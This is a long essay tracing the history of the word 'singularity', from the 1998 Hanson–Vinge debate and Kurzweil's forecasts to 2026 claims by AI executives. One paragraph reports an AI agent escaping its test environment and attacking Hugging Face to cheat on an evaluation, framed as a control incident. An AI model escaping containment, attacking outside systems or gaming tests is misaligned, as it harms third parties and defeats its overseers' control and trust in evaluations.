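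Hanson objected to the assumption that every step is equally hard. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. If each step is also 1 per cent harder than the last, the added difficulty cancels the added productivity, and every step takes a week. The engineer still improves by 1 per cent a week but doesn't speed up.

Other rates of difficulty show where the boundary lies. Productivity doubles after about 70 steps in every case. The times below assume the first step takes a week.

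| Extra difficulty of each step | Weeks for productivity to double | Weeks for it to double again | Weeks for endless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 25 | 101 |
| 0.5 per cent | 59 | 42 | 202 |
| 1 per cent | 70 | 70 | No limit |
| 2 per cent | 100 | 200 | No limit |

Rising difficulty therefore prevents a runaway only if it rises at least as fast as productivity. If each improvement is half a per cent harder than the last, the runaway still happens but takes twice as long. The growth models that Sandberg later reviewed have the same threshold.

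Hanson offered evidence that the difficulty of further improvement keeps pace with growing ability. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

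Chip design is his best example because, as Finney had pointed out in 1996, computers already help to design their successors. The table gives a steady doubling time when each step is 1 per cent harder. His other examples are weaker because a student or a factory worker gets better at using a mind but does not redesign it. Even the chip engineers had better tools rather than better brains. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect difficulty to rise, but cannot show how fast difficulty would rise for a machine rewriting itself.

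During the open discussion Hanson concentrated on timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that humanity's descendants might become hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge still relied on his 1993 comparison with evolution, in which faster minds test ideas faster. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of progress.

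Hal Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. Once they did most of it, he argued, the total amount of thinking would grow as fast as computing power. Hanson answered that the total would then double about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's singularity.

Hanson disputed Vinge's reason for expecting abrupt change more than the possibility of it. In work from the same year, which Sandberg summarises in his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, Hanson found that the world economy had doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each shift made growth more than a hundred times faster. Another shift of that size would make the economy double within weeks, and Hanson thought one might come in the twenty-first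 century.

Hanson also challenged Yudkowsky's argument that computers doing research on computers would keep halving their own doubling time. Yudkowsky had put this argument at the top of his outline for the public two years earlier. Hanson wrote that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computers had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the argument as an illustration of feedback, and that it did "not describe a plausible situation".

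### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Unlike most doubters Vinge had met, Max More was confident that AI would reach the human level, but he doubted that it would quickly jump beyond it. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he argued, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to use it to make people fundamentally smarter. Running such a mind faster would not help much, because a community of researchers can already divide up a problem and work on its parts at the same time. Without better ideas about intelligence, More thought, the step to real superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

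Max More also argued that a superintelligence would not change the world overnight, because it would need money, experimental results and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to see clear gains in productivity. The speed-up would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

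The argument about institutions is convincing for anything that requires factories, permits or customers, but less so for a mind improving itself, which might need only computer time. A mind that had already improved greatly might also find ways around slow institutions. More allowed for an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robots already existed when the superintelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky called More's doubt about the jump the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that an AI with every human ability would already be more than human, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and the computer would check a million moves in an instant. He added that an AI might perceive computer code as directly as people perceive shapes, which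 would make it far better than any human at rewriting its code.

Yudkowsky then strengthened the objection himself, arguing that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so that level might be a natural sticking point for any mind. He replied that people cannot rewire their own brains, so the level they evolved to is little evidence of where a self-modifying program would stop. This reply weakens the comparison but does not show that there is no such sticking point.

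In his own comment, Sandberg considered whether one group could leave everybody else behind. Rapid growth widens the gaps between those who have a technology and those who do not, while trade, publication and imitation narrow them. Mobile phones were a toy of the rich in 1980s Sweden, but by 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes owned one. He doubted that a superintelligent AI would give its first owner power over all others, because rivals would be working on prototypes at the same time. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them.

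Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he agreed that a slow one would be much safer and said he hoped for it. He thought the worst case was an arms race in which two countries believed that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently, and took enormous risks in the final hours.

### Goldfish and butterflies

Hanson thought the comparison with goldfish assumed that minds lie on a single scale and that no creature understands one much higher up. Goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently cannot think abstractly. Humans can, and groups of them can understand things that no member understands alone. He saw little reason to think people could not learn whatever concepts they needed to understand a superhuman mind. He wrote that he saw "no sharp horizon", only the usual fog of possibilities.

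Damien Sullivan argued that a person could work through any computer's program by hand. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a machine that needs a quintillion (10^18) internal states. The brain has about 10^14 connections, so a person with enough paper could carry out every step but never hold the whole pattern in mind. This is a good reply about one person, but Hanson was relying on groups, and by the same figures ten thousand brains together have as many connections as the machine has states. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson showed whether a group can grasp a whole that none of its members can.

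Finney wrote that insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that often applies to people. A butterfly, for example, treats a human as a large animal that might catch it, and sensibly flies away. People might likewise get a few simple things right about posthumans and miss nearly everything else.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Most human mental work happens outside awareness. A superhuman mind might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, aided by extraordinarily good intuition, and people could imagine such a creature fairly well.

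Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to analyse the period after the singularity. Vinge did not rebuke anyone, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about that period himself and that, if the change came gradually, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

### Other names for it

Some contributors thought the word was causing trouble. Alexander Chislenko, who worked on theories of AI, preferred "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, can be approached from many places and always recedes. He no longer expected a single event. He thought people always get excited about whichever trend is about to peak. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had now turned to computers. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

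Peter McCluskey proposed replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the idea was useful because it led people to expect growth that curves upwards and later levels off, but that the mathematical term encouraged those with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine a vertical jump. However, Sandberg was already using "Transcension" for the version he thought most likely to stop people thinking. Broderick still preferred "the Spike", which suggests a vertical jump even more strongly than "singularity".

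Vinge accepted much of McCluskey's complaint. He agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. As before, he wanted the word to convey a place where existing models fail. He liked "the transcendence", though he noted its religious associations.

He liked "horizon" less. In a later message he wrote that earlier changes in technology had been horizons, and people had adapted to them. He expected the coming change to be more like the one from an embryo to a child, where it is hard to say that the same individual has simply moved on to better things. This comparison supports using a stronger word than "horizon", but not "singularity" in particular.

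None of the proposed replacements displaced "singularity", and Vinge kept having to explain the word. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he defined a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

### What Vinge would still defend

Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two points. He called the creation of superhuman intelligence a "plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years, and said it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

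This is much more modest than the inevitable event and the opaque wall of the 1993 essay. "Plausible" allows for failure, and "less understandable" allows for partial understanding. The two points also omit how fast the change would be. Vinge still believed it would be very fast, but he now called this speed a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge listed three broad possibilities. The singularity might not happen, or not in any recognizable form. There might be a "hard takeoff", a very fast passage to far greater intelligence, or a "soft takeoff", a gradual one. He then ranked more specific scenarios, remarking that betting on them was really foolish:

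1. A very hard takeoff in a network of many small processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and cannot manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the biophysicist Gregory Stock's idea of people and machines merging into a single global organism.

Vinge had allowed in 1993 that the singularity might never happen, but here he ranked that outcome above amplification. In 1993 he had thought amplification was probably a much easier route than AI. He gave no probabilities, so the ranking does not show how close failure was to first place. He expected Metaman to involve a very gentle takeoff. He recalled that at the 1982 conference where he first used the word "singularity", somebody in the audience had said that this version had already happened centuries ago.

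To explain why he took failure seriously, Vinge invented a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount of improvement. If computers had to become a thousand times more powerful to gain one unit of improvement, they would have to be a million times more powerful than at the start to gain a second. He did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he had not said how to measure the quality of software.

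He said he would bet on failure if people kept building large systems by ordinary engineering, with every behaviour specified in advance. He thought a singularity was likely on the way if the most powerful systems began to rely on unpredictable, biological methods and, in ten or fifteen years, seemed best described as something like animals. Developers now train their leading AI models on examples and feedback instead of writing out the rules, which is close to the sign he described.

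Vinge was also wary of how much he liked Yudkowsky's statement, in which Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge noted that this combination had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true, but added that such a claim can sometimes be correct.

### Was there a concept to test?

Hanson gave up his plan within an hour of forwarding Vinge's message, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept and an analysis specific enough to hold everyone's attention, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards, but they were not part of his concept, and he was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

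The complaint about the definition is fair, because Vinge's two points include no date or speed, and people who disagree about almost everything else could accept them. Vinge himself had warned that the scenarios in his replies were inconsistent with one another. But Hanson went too far if he meant that there had been nothing to test. The 1993 essay gave a range of dates and an argument for rapid change, and the claim about goldfish was definite enough for Hanson to attack. By 7 September Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and getting Vinge to accept a weaker version of the claim was a real result.

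Five days before Hanson's concession, Yudkowsky had rejected the rule that everyone should discuss Vinge's concept. He wrote that Vinge was busy and that a coherent analysis from a supporter counted too. Hanson was treating the singularity as an idea in Vinge's mind, whereas Yudkowsky was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that happens to a civilisation and that Vinge had noticed.

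Yudkowsky was right that a forecast does not depend on whether its most famous advocate has time to defend it. If somebody else has a better argument for a runaway, critics should answer that one. But he also thought that a serious flaw in his own version would probably apply to every other version, which is doubtful. Hanson's objection to rapid self-improvement does not apply to Metaman, which nobody expected to be rapid, and the difficulty of uploading a brain is little evidence about AI. If each supporter may supply a different analysis, critics can refute one after another without refuting the general claim, which is the problem Hanson had tried to prevent by choosing a single version.

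Yudkowsky described the problem well in a parody of the Bible that he posted on 18 September, in which each person sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees a place where models break down, the economist sees rapid but familiar growth, and Yudkowsky, who calls himself a cognitive engineer, sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world. Mitchell Porter had suggested a more systematic approach, a grid with one axis for each assumption on which the scenarios differed, so that empty cells would show what nobody had considered. As the discussion was ending, Porter joked that he had discovered what would actually happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

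The debate did not settle what the word meant. Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, which links to the discussion, still includes the sentence "There is no clear definition". The debate also left open whether the difficulty of improving a mind grows faster than the mind's abilities. Hanson used examples from schools, factories and chip design, and Yudkowsky had a design for a program that did not exist, but nobody had measurements of a mind that could improve itself. In his later survey, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*, Sandberg still found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the hardest problem in the field, because solving it seemed to require either understanding superhuman minds in general or finding a way to set bounds on their abilities and rate of growth.

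## How did the word reach a wide public, and what do its users mean by it now?

At the start of the century, few people outside these circles had heard of the singularity. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, guessed that "only a few tens of thousands" had come across the idea, mostly through the web. Four years later the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the word in the title of a bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, and gave it a new meaning.

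### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil argued from trends. He held that people use each generation of a technology to make the next, so its power keeps multiplying, and he called this the law of accelerating returns. He plotted such growth for computer memory, DNA sequencing, the number of machines on the internet and the resolution of brain scans. In his account, each individual technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, but by then another has taken over. In computing, for example, vacuum tubes replaced relays, and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected improvement in ordinary chips to slow by about 2020 and thought carbon nanotubes were the most likely replacement.

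Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth, objected that real growth eventually levels off for good. If so, a quantity that has reached what Kurzweil called "the knee in the curve" can grow only about another hundredfold. Kurzweil's forecast requires far more growth than that, so it depends on a new technology taking over whenever an old one stalls. By his count this had happened four times in computing, an encouraging but short record.

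Kurzweil based his date for the singularity on projected computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion brains would perform 10^26. He projected that the computers built each year would match that total by the early 2030s, but he did not count this as the singularity because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations a second and people to spend a billion times that sum, about a trillion dollars, on computing each year. The intelligence created each year would then be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, so he set the date at 2045. In a 2024 sequel he kept that date and his earlier forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

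This calculation does not depend on machines designing better machines. Kurzweil expected machines to improve themselves, but the date would be the same if human engineers did all the work, as long as progress followed the same curve.

Kurzweil also expected people to become part of the singularity rather than be left behind. Implants and microscopic robots would gradually add artificial thinking to biological thinking, and the resulting intelligence would "continue to represent the human civilization". Vinge had described a similar route, intelligence amplification, but he also wrote that the human era would end. Kurzweil's version gives readers a place in the future, which probably helped the book sell. He still holds this view, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he describes putting language into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are".

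### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, responded to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* with a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He objected that an exponential curve has no special point and only seems to have one because of how people draw it. If something doubles every year, its line on a ten-year chart stays near the bottom until about year seven, when it reaches an eighth of its final height, and then shoots up. On a twenty-year chart of the same growth, the first ten years all lie in the bottom thousandth, and the line seems to take off around year seventeen. People at any date can look ahead and see a steep rise, so the singularity is always near and never arrives.

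Kurzweil replied that Kelly had misread the metaphor, which compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole rather than to a point where something becomes infinite. An event horizon is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to see past.

This refutes the idea that Kurzweil expected infinite growth, which his book had already denied, but it does not answer Kelly's main complaint. The event horizon of a black hole has a definite location, which physicists can calculate from the black hole's mass, but nothing in an exponential curve marks out 2045. Kurzweil chose a billion times human intelligence as his threshold, and if he had chosen a million times, the same curves would have given a date several years earlier. He could fairly say that historians also choose such thresholds, and that the industrial revolution was real although nobody can name the day it began, but that would make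 the date only a convention.

The event horizon is also an awkward metaphor for Kurzweil's version of the singularity. He devoted much of a 652-page book to predictions about life after the singularity, and he expected people to expand their minds along the way. Vinge had already conceded to a friend in robotics that the future might remain intelligible to someone who expanded their mind in this way.

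### Conferences, courses and philosophers

The Singularity Institute organised the first Singularity Summit in 2006, at Stanford University, and held one every year until 2012. Kurzweil spoke there, as did doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who complained that hardly any scientists were examining the idea seriously. The Summits brought Kurzweil's readers together with people from the mailing lists, although the two groups meant different things by the word. Yudkowsky wrote his essay separating the different meanings during these years.

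Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University in 2009. The unaccredited private institute, funded by companies such as the software maker Autodesk, offered a ten-week programme for graduates and shorter courses for executives. Its stated mission was to teach leaders to use "exponential technologies" against "humanity's grand challenges". The singularity had been a reason to expect the end of ordinary human affairs, but a student could pursue this mission without believing that anyone would ever build a superhuman mind.

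Academic philosophers came to the subject late. In his 2010 article, David Chalmers wrote that people had discussed the singularity mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Institute's workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. He used the word in what he called its core sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything became infinite. This sense did not depend on Kurzweil's curves or date. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published the article, later printed replies, including Hutter's paper on whether intelligence can explode. The volume *Singularity Hypotheses* followed in 2012 and also included opponents such as Modis, whose chapter was titled "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

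Many AI researchers remained unconvinced. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reporting in 2012 on a panel of their colleagues, regretted a tendency to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" at the expense of nearer problems. In the mid-2010s, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Twenty-nine per cent thought it likely or quite likely, 21 per cent put the chance at about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey came before the systems that now prompt people to say the singularity has begun.

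### The heads of AI companies

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." Fox Business, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, reports the post and quotes his explanation that it was about either the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when "the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens". On the second reading, people could pass through the singularity without noticing, whereas the opaque wall Vinge described would be hard to miss.

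That June Altman was more direct. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He used "event horizon" to mean a point of no return, as Hutter had, rather than a limit on what anyone can foresee, since he went on to make forecasts. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

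Altman also accepted Kelly's premise, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Kelly had used this observation to argue that there is no singularity to arrive at, whereas Altman used it to explain why the singularity feels ordinary. "Wonders become routine," he wrote, and then people expect them. Vinge made a similar prediction in 1993, that even radical ideas would quickly become commonplace, but he took this as a sign that the singularity was approaching, while Altman treats it as the singularity itself.

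By July 2026 Altman had stopped hedging. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A week earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, replying to a post about this and other advances, wrote, "We are in the Singularity". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk had already said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Neither man defined the word in these remarks.

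The escape is weak evidence for either man's claim. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still trying to complete a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The incident concerns control, which Good treated as a separate question from the intelligence explosion.

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe with his brother John, has given the most exact date for the start of the singularity, and his wording grew more confident over the year. CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity* quotes him as seeing "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. (Gizmodo, which dates the remark to February, quotes it without the hedge.) At Stripe's spring conference, the hosts proclaimed "day 119 of the singularity",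 or 29 April if counted from New Year's Day, as they recall in Stripe's *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross in conversation with John and Patrick Collison*.

In August the brothers and a colleague wrote to investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The letter, Stripe (2026), calls the word "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and explains that they had only seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start companies. Kahn quotes them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which leaves out that they had picked the date themselves. As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out, they also argued that being a private company suited such a period, which suggested that Stripe would not sell shares to the public soon.

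Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case that the singularity had begun. On 17 October 2026 he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and he published the text as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*. He said that "this year we have gained convincing evidence" of it, citing AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and robotic laboratories that AI systems can operate remotely. His best example was a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties, but it flagged some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists found subtle mistakes in their own calculations and raised its score to 49 out of 50.

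Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Kahn. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, called this wording "safer". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced much more on some than on others. He also doubted that future people would single out any one moment as the singularity.

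The US government prefers the term "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order required federal agencies to use for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reported.

### Testing the claim

All these people run companies that benefit if others think AI is transforming the world, so their evidence deserves more weight than their confidence. Whether that evidence supports their claims depends on what they mean by "singularity".

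| Whose sense | What must be true for "we are in the singularity" |
|---|---|
| Good | Machines that outdo people at every intellectual activity are designing still better machines, at an unprecedented speed |
| Vinge | A greater-than-human intelligence exists, and people's old models of the world no longer work |
| Kurzweil | People are merging with machines whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity |
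| Clark | Science and technology are advancing faster than people can make sense of them |
| Stripe | Long-run economic trends have turned sharply upwards |

The claim is easiest to defend in Stripe's sense. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through one of Stripe's products more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year. He also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data, which found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. AI tools that let one person do the work of several are a plausible cause of these large changes. But a boom in small companies does not require anything smarter than a human being, and it doesn't even meet Ulam's standard, that human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

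The claim is false for now in Kurzweil's sense. People use AI constantly, but they have not merged with it, and nobody has shown that machines add a billion times humanity's intelligence each year. The fast progress that Clark described does fit Kurzweil's general picture. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 94 per cent in 2026. But scores cannot pass 100 per cent, so they cannot show whether the underlying ability is growing exponentially.

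Kurzweil's 2026 wording is broad enough to affect whether the merger can be said to have begun. If building a machine that uses language counts as expanding who we are, then the merger is under way, but by that definition it arguably began with the invention of writing.

Good's sense requires a loop in which machines improve machines, and there is now some measurement of this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

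Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had any such figure to argue over in 1998. The figure shows that the loop exists and can produce a noticeable gain, but it does not show a runaway. A single improvement in how researchers work could double the pace once, after which progress would continue at the new rate. In a runaway the pace would have to keep rising, so a second, faster doubling would be much stronger evidence.

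Clark told his audience that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This figure and the twofold figure for progress cover different periods, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research. Still, if ten times the code comes with only twice the progress, something else is limiting the work, such as computing power, the time experiments take, or the supply of good ideas. Hanson and Max More both expected obstacles of this kind.

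In 2025, Altman called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. An article from the University of Sydney uses this distinction as an objection, arguing that a model never edits its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while it runs, and that each improvement happens inside a process people started. This counts against the idea of an independent machine, but less against Good, who imagined people teaching a machine how it worked and then asking it to design a better one. A model that helps to train its successor fits that description without editing itself.

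The bigger difficulty is that Good's definition requires a machine to outdo people at every intellectual activity, and present systems do not. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark described Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks, such as buying a ticket before the sale ends, in which a delay can cause failure. The best model passed 36 per cent. When the researchers stopped the clock while the models were thinking, models with high reasoning settings passed closer to 70 or 80 per cent. So the loop has started before the ultraintelligent machine exists, whereas Good had put the machine first.

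Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. The best evidence of it is in work on open mathematical problems, where the machines are superhuman by any ordinary standard. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems, some of them famous. Clark gives another example in *Import AI 480*. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Experts had still not settled it about 18 years later, when a system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof.

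The proofs give less support to Vinge's "opaque wall", because a person can follow them step by step and a program can check each step. They look more like the work of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind that is only faster, than of the strong kind. They fit his modest position of 1998 better than his 1993 essay.

The people who announce the singularity also still use their old models of the world. Clark advised governments to build laboratories and power supplies, and cited Anthropic's modelling, which had the US economy reaching $44 trillion by 2030 if AI systems could do a broad range of tasks by themselves and businesses adopted them quickly. The economy was about $30 trillion in 2025, so it would have to grow roughly 8 per cent a year, doubling in about nine years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but Hanson, a sceptic about Vinge's singularity, had thought the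 next great shift might make the world economy double within weeks.

Clark's own definition differs from the one he quoted to the IMF. The passage he read from Vinge begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. In his newsletter, Clark defines the singularity as the period when people can no longer make sense of scientific and technological progress as fast as it happens. Like Max More's lexicon of the 1990s, his definition keeps the difficulty of understanding but drops the superhuman mind. Clark also replaces Vinge's worry that people could not foresee what was coming with a worry that they cannot keep up with what has already arrived.

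Mathematics meets this definition now. Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's papers. AI systems can produce more in the meantime. But if the definition refers to what one person can absorb, science met it long ago, since nobody can read everything published even in one field. Finney made much the same complaint about the prediction horizon in 1996. The definition is more useful if it refers to whole fields, because then we can ask whether the experts in a field are falling further behind each year.

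The answer will probably vary by field. A computer can check a proof in Lean without any experiment, but a new drug must be tested in people, however quickly an AI system designed it. Clark warned the IMF that a flood of proposed drugs would achieve little if people could test only a few. For the same reason, More had predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity".

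## Why did the people who made the word known distance themselves from it?

Some of the people who had made the word "singularity" known stopped using it before the heads of AI companies began to announce that the singularity had arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it up, the Singularity Institute sold its name, and Nick Bostrom avoided the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Vernor Vinge, who began the modern use of the word, kept the word itself. The common conclusion that its originators disowned it is therefore only partly right.

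### Vinge kept the word and claimed less for it

Vinge gave his plainest disclaimer to Damien Broderick, who was writing *The Spike*: "My 'technological singularity' is really quite limited." He thought it plausible that people would soon create superhuman intelligences, and that prediction beyond that point would differ in kind from earlier forecasts. He did not "necessarily see any vertical asymptotes", meaning dates at which growth becomes infinite. Broderick quoted the disclaimer in July 2001 to a mailing list whose members were arguing about what "singularity" meant.

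Vinge had never promised infinity, so on that point he was clarifying his claim rather than retreating from it. But his stated confidence did fall. In 1993 he had called the event an inevitable consequence of human competition, and now he called it plausible. *The Spike* first came out in 1997 and was revised in 2001, so he may have said this before Robin Hanson's 1998 debate, in which he weakened his claim in much the same way.

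Broderick admitted that enthusiasts, including himself, were taking the idea "much farther than Vinge". In the same passage he described a wall of "technological novelties" that would block our view of the future sometime between 2030 and 2100. Vinge's 1993 essay attributed the obstacle to minds greater than ours and placed it between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge also joked about the word. In notes for a 2005 talk, he explained it by analogy with mathematics and physics, then added a third explanation, "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", with a smiley face. In the same notes, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing".

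In February 2007 he gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. Of all his titles, this is the most likely to suggest that he had changed his mind, but in a note for anyone "surfing this talk out of context", Vinge (2007) wrote that he still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He had also described how the singularity might fail to happen in 1993, 1998 and 2005, although an advance notice in Portigal's *Vinge Binge* promised that he would "challenge his own idea for the first time".

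The occasion explains the title. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, a speaker discussing the next ten thousand years has to suppose that it does not happen. Vinge imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity had gone. In his scenario, software projects that try to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Demand for faster chips then falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without hitting a physical barrier. He described three possible sequels: a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He feared the cycle was much more plausible than the golden age.

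Vinge's notes for the talk call a singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, but the Long Now Foundation's summary omits the qualifier and has him calling it "the most likely outcome". Somebody could agree with the notes and still think a catastrophe more likely.

Vinge's claims may not have become steadily more modest. In 1998, when Hanson questioned him, he defended only the claim that later progress would be less understandable than earlier progress. But in the notes, which he wrote later, he said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He seems to have been more careful with critics than with a general audience.

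Vinge also lists a talk on group minds that he gave at Singularity University in 2012. He evidently did not mind speaking at an institution with the word in its name, even though the word had come to mean something much broader there.

### Broderick wanted a shorter word

Broderick used "singularity" as well as his own alternative, "the Spike", so the alternative does not show that he rejected the word. In March 2002 a member of a mailing list asked why he did not say "the singularity" like everyone else. Broderick (2002), in *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, replied that of course he did say it. He had chosen "Spike" because it was shorter and plainer, as he had told the Extropians in 1996, and because a spike is easy to picture.

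He then questioned whether shorter words catch on more easily. He pointed out that people say "microwave oven", although science-fiction writers of the 1940s had expected the shorter "radar oven". He regretted that his coinage might seem disrespectful to Vinge and to Yudkowsky's circle. He also expected Ray Kurzweil's forthcoming book to "crush my neologism in one fat blow". That book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out three years later, and "singularity" remained the usual term.

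Damien Broderick objected to the word rather than the idea. In a 2005 interview with *Locus*, he said he had coined "Spike" just because "singularity" seemed "kind of clunky". He thought Vinge's idea was probably true of the real world, and he saw no obvious reason why runaway change should ever stop. This went further than Vinge's own claim, which Vinge had described to him as limited.

Brad Templeton, who had published a hypertext edition of Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, made a better case against the word in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). He argued that it was wrong to people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. His example was the origin of language. Creatures without speech could not have understood poetry however long anyone spent explaining it, so language was a singularity in Vinge's sense. Yet it developed continuously, and nobody could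 point to the moment when language became capable of Shakespeare.

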